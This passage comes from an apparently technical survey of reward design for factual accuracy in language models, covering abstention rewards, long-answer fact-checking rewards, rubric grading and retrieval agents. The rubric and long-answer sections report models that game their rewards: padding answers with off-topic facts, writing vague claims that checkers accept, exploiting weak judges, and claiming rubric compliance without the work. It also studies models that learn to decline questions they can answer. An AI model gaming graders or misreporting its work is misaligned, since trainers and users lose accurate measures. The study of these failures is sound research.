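| Reward with λ = 4.5 | +1 | −4.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65 |
| Advantage among seven abstentions | +2.65 | −2.65 | 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65 = +1.06 |

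The model should decline this question, because 70% is below the threshold of 82%. Yet the training signal teaches it to answer, as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. The same happens with any question it has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right.

The effect occurs only when answers are rare, well below one attempt in eight for groups of eight. Once the model answers more often, the intended penalty matters again and discourages answering. The answer rate on these questions should therefore settle at a level that depends on group size, whatever penalty the developer chose.

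Training methods that subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keep the intended threshold, but they don't prevent the collapse. Discarding groups in which every attempt earned the same reward doesn't help much either. The remaining groups give a stronger signal per training step, but the program has to generate more answers to find them, so the reward's expected effect per generated answer stays the same.

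### Evidence for the theory

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions. They chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points, and made the model use its first token to choose whether to answer or refuse. They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model could usually answer.

Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability stayed at 100%, which is good evidence that the hard questions caused the drop.

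A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering returned to 100%, but the average reached only 65%, so the model was still declining many questions it could answer. One run isn't enough to show how often recovery happens, and few developers would train a model for 6,000 steps while it was declining to answer.

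These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so they don't test whether group scoring turns every penalty into 1. Che and colleagues tested that separately by training four parameters on top of a frozen model, and the results matched the prediction for penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

The work is a preprint, and its proofs don't cover an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They assume that certain parts of the model don't share parameters, but a Transformer uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments did use ordinary Transformers, but only from the Qwen2.5 family, and they didn't test refusals written in the model's own words.

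Che and colleagues also have to explain why TruthRL didn't collapse. They point out that it used a penalty of 1, which group scoring leaves unchanged, and that its retrieved documents may have made answering earn more reward on average than declining. This may not be the whole explanation, because without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B began with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG but still answered about a third of the questions after training.

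### Deciding to abstain after training

Che and colleagues propose training the model to report its confidence on every question, and applying a threshold for declining only after release. Because the model always answers during training, it can't learn to avoid feedback by declining.

One method combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness, which had twice the Brier score's weight in the experiments. With the smaller model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The single run with the larger model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

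This is probably the safest repair because it avoids the collapse and lets a developer change the threshold without retraining. But the experiments used a small program to read confidence from the model's internal numbers. They don't show that the method would work as well if the model had to write its confidence in its answer, such as "70%". Stated confidence can also be far off on unfamiliar subjects.

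### KARL's two stages

KARL keeps abstention in training, but the reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If at least one attempt in the group is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no attempt is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to recall more answers, and half use KARL's reward, so that it still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model completely stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't undo this because there were no abstentions left to reward.

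| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Gao and colleagues report that KARL does best on every dataset. They use a reliability score, which for Qwen in this table is 51 with KARL and 26 with the ternary reward. If the score is instead right answers minus wrong ones, the ternary reward scores higher with Qwen, 7 to 2. KARL scores higher with Llama, 26 to 23, but it would score lower there too at thresholds above 60%.

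KARL probably leaves more errors because it treats a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model guesses blindly on a question with four options, at least one of eight attempts will be right about 90% of the time, and KARL will then punish abstention as heavily as a wrong answer. Sampling more attempts per question makes this more likely. KARL is therefore reasonable for a developer who wants to keep coverage high, but a poor choice when wrong answers could do serious harm.

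### TIAR's reweighting

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward, then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of "I don't know", where p is the share of answered attempts that are right. In a group with two right answers, five wrong and one abstention, p is 2/7, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.44 to 0.87. With five right and two wrong, the advantage falls from −0.44 to −0.87.

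The method adjusts the advantage instead of the reward because changing the reward would also move the group's average. On hard questions, this would weaken the signal from the few right answers. In a test, changing the reward lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

The adjustment strengthens signals that the ternary reward already gives and leaves the threshold at 50%. It also seems unlikely to prevent a collapse, because it adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining when all the answers in a group are wrong and does nothing when every attempt is an abstention.

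The reported gains are small. TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best abstention scores in five of six categories, but the results section lists only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

### Explaining what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for explaining why it can't answer. If someone asks how much ibuprofen to give a child but doesn't state the child's age, "I don't know" is less useful than "I don't know, because the dose depends on the child's age."

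Saying "I don't know" earns 0.3 points on a question with missing information or a false premise, and a correct explanation earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. Any response can also earn a point for using the required format. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the researchers first fine-tuned on examples of good refusals.

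| | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with a correct explanation | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| The same, with no penalty for declining answerable questions | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

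The penalty for declining answerable questions prevented much of the over-abstention, but it gives "I don't know" a lower reward than a wrong answer, so a model that doesn't know a birthday would score higher by inventing one. The method suits questions that leave out necessary information. A developer would need a different reward for facts the model hasn't learned. A language model judged the explanations in both training and testing, so a person should check a sample.

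### What to monitor during training

Average reward can't distinguish a model that is learning from one that is falling silent. With a penalty of 1, a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong averages −0.2. If it later gets one right, one wrong and declines 98, it averages 0. A developer should therefore track these signs as well:

- **The answer rate on easy questions.** Before training, set aside a few hundred questions that the model reliably gets right. If it starts to decline them, force it to answer. If it is still right, it has kept the knowledge and the reward is suppressing it.
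- **The share of right answers among those given.** This should rise as the model abstains more. If it stays flat, the model is probably abstaining at random.
- **The make-up of each group.** Many groups with only wrong answers and abstentions are an early warning, and many with only abstentions mean that learning has nearly stopped. If there are no abstentions at all, the model can't learn when to use them.
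- **How often answers appear in a group.** If the program divides by the standard deviation and most groups contain one answer or none, the model is probably not learning from the intended penalty.
- **The grader's mistakes.** Have a person check a sample of the answers it marked wrong, especially if abstention rises suddenly.

The models that Che and colleagues trained collapsed within ten steps, so a developer should check these signs and save a copy of the model every few steps at the start of training. If the answer rate on easy questions drops, it is better to return to an earlier copy and change the reward or the mix of questions than to wait for the model to recover.

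## Rewards for long answers

A reward for a short answer only has to reflect whether the answer is right, wrong or withheld. A long answer, such as a biography or a page of medical advice, may mix correct and incorrect sentences and omit the most important information. The reward has to combine all of this into one number, and the model can neglect anything that number doesn't reflect.

### How a model can score well by saying little, or by changing the subject

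Suppose a model writes two versions of a biography. One makes two claims, both true, so its factual precision is 100%. The other makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, so its precision is 90%. If the reward is precision, training makes the first version more probable, although the second contains nine times as many facts. A reward given only when every claim is true makes this problem worse. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being true, an answer with two claims gets the reward 81% of the time and one with 20 claims gets it 12% of the time.

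If the reward also counts true facts, a model can easily raise its score by adding ones that don't answer the question. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. At the extreme, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and score very well on both precision and detail.

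### Preference pairs ranked by a fact-checker

Researchers first used automatic fact-checking to prepare training data, where its slowness matters less. Tian and colleagues (2023) scored a model's own answers with FActScore and paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

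*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that this made answers less detailed. The table shows the results for Llama-2 70B. The last column gives how often, on general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of the model with ordinary preference tuning.

| Training | Precision, biographies | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
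| The same, then ordinary preference tuning | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| The same, then factual pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on factual pairs alone produced about a third fewer unsupported facts than ordinary preference tuning, but also a fifth fewer supported ones. FLAME avoids losing supported facts mainly by using both factual and ordinary preference pairs, and its biographies contain slightly more supported facts than those from ordinary preference tuning. It adds factual pairs only for instructions that call for facts, not for requests such as a story about a pig on the moon, and it discards a pair if one answer follows the instruction much better than the other. However, FLAME leaves more unsupported facts than training on factual pairs alone.

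The source of the preferred answers also matters. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on rankings of biographies it had written, and its precision rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the preferred answers were instead biographies the model had written using retrieved documents, its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though those biographies had a precision of 55.4%. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can cause errors.

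### Checking facts during training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Meta released in August 2025, moved the fact-checking into reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7,000 prompts that Llama 4 had written to resemble real questions, such as how credit card interest works. For each of 3,000 prompts, the Llama-3.1 model wrote ten answers with reasoning, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the most precise one. They used the other 4,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with four attempts per prompt.

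The reward for an answer in the right format is:

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μJ

- F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.
- J is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.
- λ (lambda) and μ (mu) set the weight of detail and of relevance.

An answer in the wrong format earns −1. The table applies the formula to three answers, assuming the judge prefers only the second one to the original model's answer.

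| Answer | Precision | F/(T + 1) alone | With detail (λ = 0.1) | With relevance (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 claims, both true | 100% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 20 claims, 18 true, all relevant | 90% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 20 true claims, mostly off the subject | 100% | 0.95 | 1.26 | 0.95 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. An answer with only true claims needs six of them to match the score of an answer with 18 true claims out of 20. The relevance term is only just large enough to rank the useful answer first. An answer with 40 true but off-topic claims would score 0.98 and beat it.

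To count the claims quickly enough during training, the researchers used the faster version of VeriScore described earlier. They split the work across eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B and ran the web searches in parallel.

The researchers tested the model on LongFact, the FActScore biographies, the hard sets of FactBench and FACTORY, and two collections of factual questions, FAVA and AlpacaFact. The table gives averages over the six sets. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answer was better than the original model's.

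| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

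The second loophole appears in the third row. Rewarding detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the judge rated these answers lowest because the model had added general statements with little bearing on the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this, though precision was less than two points lower than when precision alone was rewarded.

The first loophole didn't appear when precision was the only reward. The number of supported claims rose, possibly because of the 1 in the denominator. Chen and colleagues also set λ to 0 for the model they present as their main result, so it has no explicit reward for detail. Their DPO model, trained on the same prompts, reached nearly the same precision (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

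The largest gain was on FACTORY's hard questions, where precision rose from 22% to 55% and supported claims from 8 to 20 per answer. Training on 4,000 prompts about other topics is unlikely to have taught the model so many obscure facts. More likely, it began stating facts it already knew or replaced risky claims with safer ones. A sample answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows both changes. The original model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits. The trained model left these out and added the street address, but it also wrote that the hospital "has undergone significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city". A checker can easily find support for such a vague statement, which counts as much as the year the hospital opened.

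### Paying only when every claim is true

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the all-or-nothing reward. An answer earns 1 if a model judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. It then loses up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to another 0.2 for garbled text. The judge checks each answer against stored documents instead of searching the web. The model being trained also sees the documents for some questions, but not for others.

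The penalty for thin answers is often too small to prevent them. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, a thin answer with two claims gets an average reward of 0.90 − 0.2 = 0.70, while a full answer with ten claims gets 0.60. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
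| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 |

The biographies clearly improved, because the model had been inventing most of what it wrote. On the other two tests, the model was already fairly accurate, and training removed many more true claims than false ones. A developer should therefore be more willing to use a strict reward on subjects where the model makes up a lot of its claims.

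The share of biographies without errors rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts a refusal as correct. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had refused about 30% of the questions, so refusals may account for most of the rise.

They also tried two other ways to discourage brevity. One gave an extra reward when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. It barely increased the number of claims, probably because the judge kept choosing the shorter and more accurate answer. The other rewarded answers according to their number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

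### Checklists prepared in advance

Counting claims can't tell a model which facts it left out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, deals with this by preparing a checklist for each question before training starts. The method, KLCF, works as follows:

1. The model answers each question eight times.
2. A program splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
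3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become the checklist, which has about 11 facts.
4. The researchers train a second model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can estimate whether a claim is true without looking it up.
5. During reinforcement learning, an answer earns points for including facts from the checklist, for not contradicting them, and for making claims that the second model considers true.

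Smaller rewards cover general quality, format and length. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The recall and precision figures are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 judged the LongFact answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to original, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 44% | |
| Checklist only | 68% | 42% | 95% |
| Truth estimate only | 37% | 72% | 37% |
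| Both | 68% | 55% | 95% |

Training with only the truth estimate as the reward led to the usual loss of detail. Using only the checklist did not improve precision, which fell slightly on LongFact, yet the judge preferred that model's answers 95% of the time. Such a win rate may mostly reflect length and polish, so it is poor evidence of accuracy.

A simpler reward may provide much of KLCF's advantage. Starting from a different version of the model, the researchers also tried FActScore as the reward, which lowered recall on LongWiki from 50% to 47%. When they added a bonus for the number of claims, recall rose to 62% and precision was 57%, compared with 66% and 60% for KLCF. Recall here counts supported claims up to a target of 32, so it can't show whether KLCF is better at including the facts that matter.

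KLCF's clearer benefit is speed. Computing the rewards takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore. The preparation takes about 20 hours, but the time saved during training makes up for this after roughly 78 steps.

The checklist misses any fact that the model doesn't state in at least one of its eight attempts. If none of them mentions that ibuprofen can increase bleeding in people on warfarin, the warning won't be on the list, and the model will lose no reward by omitting it. For facts like that, a developer needs a list from a specialist. The truth estimate is also imperfect, with 83% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

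### Rubrics that reward completeness

The reward can also come from a rubric. A model judge checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets. This reward measures recall, so it has the opposite weakness to a precision reward. In RubricHub, a widely used collection, about 90% of the items ask for something to be present and 9% for something to be absent. An answer usually loses no reward for a false statement that the rubric doesn't mention.

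Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions from RubricHub. Strong judges grading with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those comparing the answers without it preferred the original, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less correct, less concise and less relevant.

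In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with the same model. After they trained it with an ordinary rubric reward, its medical answers beat the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons. Their remedy, FORK, also measures what share of an answer's sentences are both necessary and correct. Each rubric item has one point of credit, which is divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge.

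Suppose an answer to the warfarin question has four true sentences, and the rubric has three equally weighted items: warn about bleeding, advise asking a doctor, and mention paracetamol.

| Sentence | Credit | Necessary at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding and says to ask a doctor | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Repeats the warning about bleeding | 0.5 | No |
| Suggests paracetamol | 1 | Yes |
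| Says when ibuprofen was invented | 0 | No |

Recall is 100%, but precision is 50%. FORK's reward is a harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.67 if they have equal weight. Deleting the second and fourth sentences would raise the reward to 1. The ordinary rubric reward would be 1 with or without those sentences.

Medical answers from the model trained with FORK beat the original model's in 68.0% of comparisons. On HealthBench, they won 74.1% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward won 22.1%. FORK's answers were also much shorter, by a factor of 2.6 in one comparison, but included about as many of the rubric's items. However, the judge model rates each sentence's correctness without a search step, so it may accept a plausible falsehood, which FORK would then reward.

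### Learning to satisfy the judge

A model can also gain reward from the judge's mistakes. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit, and counted the items that all three rejected.

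| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent new progress in both subjects was false. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern in medicine. Results were similar on HealthBench, which was independent of both the training judge and the panel. The medical model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

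The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of an item, such as warning about bleeding but not saying to ask a doctor. They gave credit for things the answer only implied. They also accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in similar proportions.

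A model can also try to raise its score simply by praising its own work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that one model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each item and give no credit for the claim itself. Requiring quotations is an easy safeguard that a trainer could use from the start. At one checkpoint in the same experiment, all eight attempts earned full marks on 41% of the prompts, so the rubric scores could no longer be used to rank the attempts on those prompts.

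Running a panel of expensive judges throughout training may not be practical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. The gap closely tracked the panel's scores in all four runs. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, when the model stopped improving. The training reward did not show this, because it peaked at or near the end of every run.

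### Whether the gains survive a different checker

The evidence on factual rewards is encouraging, but the final test is less independent of training than it looks. Chen and colleagues used different models in the checker for the final test than for training, and precision still improved. But both versions of the checker follow VeriScore's procedure, so a vague statement that passes one will probably pass the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation.

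*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* has a weaker safeguard. Qwen2.5-72B both labelled the claims used to build the rewards and graded the final factuality tests. For the biographies, it used the same copy of Wikipedia for both tasks. If that model tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the training would encourage such claims and the tests would miss them.

Wang and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B and a fixed set of documents, then tested on LongFact and the biographies with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search, which made the check more independent. The share of correct claims still rose on both tests. However, the answers on LongFact also contained fewer correct facts, so the results don't show that the answers became more useful.

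A trainer can get better evidence by sampling 200 claims from before training and 200 from after, each from a different answer, and having someone research them without knowing which model made them. The margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, small enough to confirm a gain of 23 points but not one of 5. The same person could mark whether each claim tells the user anything specific and relevant, which an automatic checker doesn't assess.

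### Choices for the trainer

For a medical chatbot, a sensible starting point is probably a reward for precision and relevance, plus a specialist's short list of facts that an answer must not omit. The table lists the main ways such training can go wrong and how each would show up on a fixed set of test questions.

| Choice | Wrong choice | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to learn from | More accurate answers full of facts the model doesn't know | Precision falls although the training data are better |
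| Reward for accuracy | Precision alone, or nothing unless every claim is true | Precision rises, but supported claims per answer fall or refusals increase |
| Reward for detail | Too much weight on the number of facts | Precision and supported claims both rise, but people like the answers less |
| Rubric | Only items that must be present | Answers get longer, and judges without the rubric prefer the original model |
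| Training judge | A cheap model that often accepts incomplete answers | The reward keeps rising while a stronger judge's scores level off |
| Version to release | The one with the highest training reward | An earlier version does better on an outside test |
| Final checker | The same model and sources as in training | The gain shrinks when a person researches the claims |

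## Retrieval and citations

Rewards can make a model more careful with what it knows, but they teach it few new facts. Retrieval can supply new facts, and it works very well on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% on SimpleQA when it can search the web, and that about 3% of that test's questions are faulty. Long answers with citations are much harder. On the paper's own benchmark, the best model with search still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

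### From question to answer

The basic procedure, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has four steps. Suppose someone who takes warfarin asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache.

1. **Form a query.** The system turns the message into search terms, such as "ibuprofen warfarin interaction".
2. **Fetch and rank passages.** A search engine or a stored collection returns candidates, and the system keeps the few that seem most relevant.
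3. **Place them before the model.** The passages go into the prompt along with the question, usually with labels so that the model can cite them.
4. **Answer.** The model writes its reply, ideally from the passages.

Many systems rank passages by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), a warfarin leaflet's is (0.6, 0.8), and a history of ibuprofen's is (1, 0). Multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the leaflet and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 for the history, so the leaflet ranks first.

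This score measures how similar the subject matter is, not whether the text is true. A web page claiming that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin could rank as high as the leaflet, and so could a leaflet from ten years ago.

### How each step fails

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The search doesn't find the right page | The query leaves out warfarin, so every passage is about dosage | Have a person check whether the passages contain the answer |
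| The page is wrong or outdated | An old leaflet gives advice that the hospital has since changed | Compare the page with a current source |
| The model overrides the page from memory | The page gives four hours between doses and the model writes six | Change the figure in the page and see whether the answer changes |
| The model guesses when the search fails | No passage mentions the combination, but the model calls it safe | Remove the relevant pages and count how often the model still answers |

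A tester who looks only at the final answer can't tell these failures apart, and they need different fixes. Training the model to follow its sources more closely won't help if the search never finds the right page.

The more searches a question takes, the more likely it is that at least one will miss the needed page. If each search independently succeeds 80% of the time, two searches both succeed 64% of the time. Splitting documents into short passages causes a loss that is harder to notice, because a heading such as "Do not take with warfarin" can end up in one passage and the list of medicines it applies to in the next.

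*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models such as GPT-4.1 get almost nothing right. Their scores are low partly because the set targets questions that such models fail, so the scores don't show how often search misleads a model in ordinary use.

A model is sometimes right to answer from memory instead of following the page. In the earlier example, the supplied text wrongly dated Google's founding to 2001, and a model that relied on its memory gave the right year. A model that always follows the page will repeat its errors, but retrieval is useless if the model always prefers its memory. Following the page is clearly the better rule for a pharmacy chatbot with a checked collection of leaflets, but it is harder to say which rule is better on the open web.

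Testers can isolate the last step by giving every model the same passages and checking whether the answers stay within them. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has run a public ranking of this kind since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer version that gives a model judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Such a ranking doesn't measure whether a system would have found the right passages.

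### Training a model to decide when and what to search

In the basic procedure, the system searches once, before the model starts working on the question. That isn't enough for a question such as "How old was Marie Curie's husband when he died?" The system has to identify her husband as Pierre Curie before it can look up his dates.

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) sorts methods by how the model learns to search. ReAct and similar methods prompt the model to alternate between reasoning and searching. Toolformer and Self-RAG fine-tune the model on examples of when and how to search, but good examples are hard to produce in large numbers. Reinforcement learning, the third approach, needs only questions with known answers.

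*Search-R1* (2025) is a widely copied example of the third approach. The model reasons in writing, and when it wants information it writes a query between special markers. The program pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the passages into the text and lets the model continue. For the question about Marie Curie's husband, a successful attempt might go like this:

1. The model searches for "Marie Curie husband" and gets a passage about Pierre Curie.
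2. It searches for "Pierre Curie born died" and gets 15 May 1859 and 19 April 1906.
3. It works out that he was 46 and gives that as its answer.

The program then compares "46" with the stored answer and rewards the whole attempt if they match. Nobody grades the queries, but good ones become more common because they tend to precede right answers. On average, the method did 41% better than ordinary retrieval with one model and 20% better with another. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement would raise a score of 30% to 36%.

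*ReSearch* (2025) uses the same general idea with GRPO, the group method described earlier, and trains the model without worked examples of reasoning.

If training rewards only the final answer, a model that searches badly but remembers that Pierre Curie died at 46 gets the same reward as one that found his dates of birth and death. The model also has the usual incentive to guess when a search fails.

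### Training a search agent to abstain

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, add a reward for declining that varies with the question. Their method, AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), begins by having a search model that was trained without abstention attempt every training question. The share of attempts that are right is p. During the new training, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining starts with a reward of:

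1 − p^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues call it the "courage" factor. A lower γ makes declining less rewarding. (They treat any p below 5% as 5%, so that even hopeless questions get some encouragement to try.)

| Earlier success rate (p) | Average reward for answering | Reward for declining, γ = 1 | Reward for declining, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
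| 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The model is better off declining the question it gets right 30% of the time when γ is 1, and answering it when γ is 0.2. If its chance of being right hasn't changed since the first measurement, the confidence threshold is 50% in the first case and about 25% in the second. As training improves the model's searches, answering becomes a better choice than the table shows.

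The method then adjusts this reward based on how often the model declines across the batch of questions. Suppose the formula implies that the model should decline 20% of them. If it declines 60%, it is halfway from 20% to declining everything, so the reward moves halfway from its starting value towards −1. For the middle question in the table, with γ at 0.2, the reward drops from 0.21 to −0.39. If the model never declines, the reward for declining rises to 1, the same as for a right answer. The program smooths these changes over several steps so that one unusual batch doesn't change the reward sharply.

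This adjustment probably prevents the collapse described in the section on rewarding abstention. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a fixed reward of only 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of questions. Group scoring is a likely reason, because in a group with no right answers, a reward of 0.05 gives declining the same advantage as a reward of 0.9 would. With AWA-RL, the reward for declining falls below zero if the model declines too often, so declining scores worse than a wrong answer and training discourages it.

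The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was first trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. It then practised on 5,000 questions with access to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 100-word passages. Each search returned five passages, and the model could take up to 20 turns. The table averages results over three tests whose questions need several facts. The wrong-answer and score columns are calculated from the published figures, and the scores use the penalties for wrong answers introduced earlier.

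| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 12 | −76 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 22 | −33 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 29 | 3 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25 | −31 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 30 | −2 |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL cut wrong answers by more than a third, while right answers fell by only about two percentage points. Among the answers the model gave, the share that were right rose from 56% to 66%. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same number of wrong answers but four percentage points fewer right ones, so varying the reward by question seems to help.

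The advantage disappears for cautious users. At a threshold of 75%, the fixed reward of 0.8 does slightly better than any version of AWA-RL. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it has the highest F-score, the measure SimpleQA uses, which only weakly discourages guessing. This score rises from 0.556 to 0.585, which their abstract reports as a gain of 2.9% (in percentage points) and their introduction as 5.2% (in relative terms).

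Changing the training data instead of the reward was unreliable. When 30% of the training questions had no answer, the model trained from scratch declined 52% of the test questions, and the model that had first imitated good searches declined 2%.

Before training, the researchers removed questions that the model got wrong in every attempt, which may have limited AWA-RL's results. They reasoned that the model couldn't learn from these questions, which is true when only correct answers earn a reward. But AWA-RL also rewards declining, and these are the questions from which a model could best learn to decline. The experiments also cover only one fairly small model, and the method needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p.

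### Checking a citation

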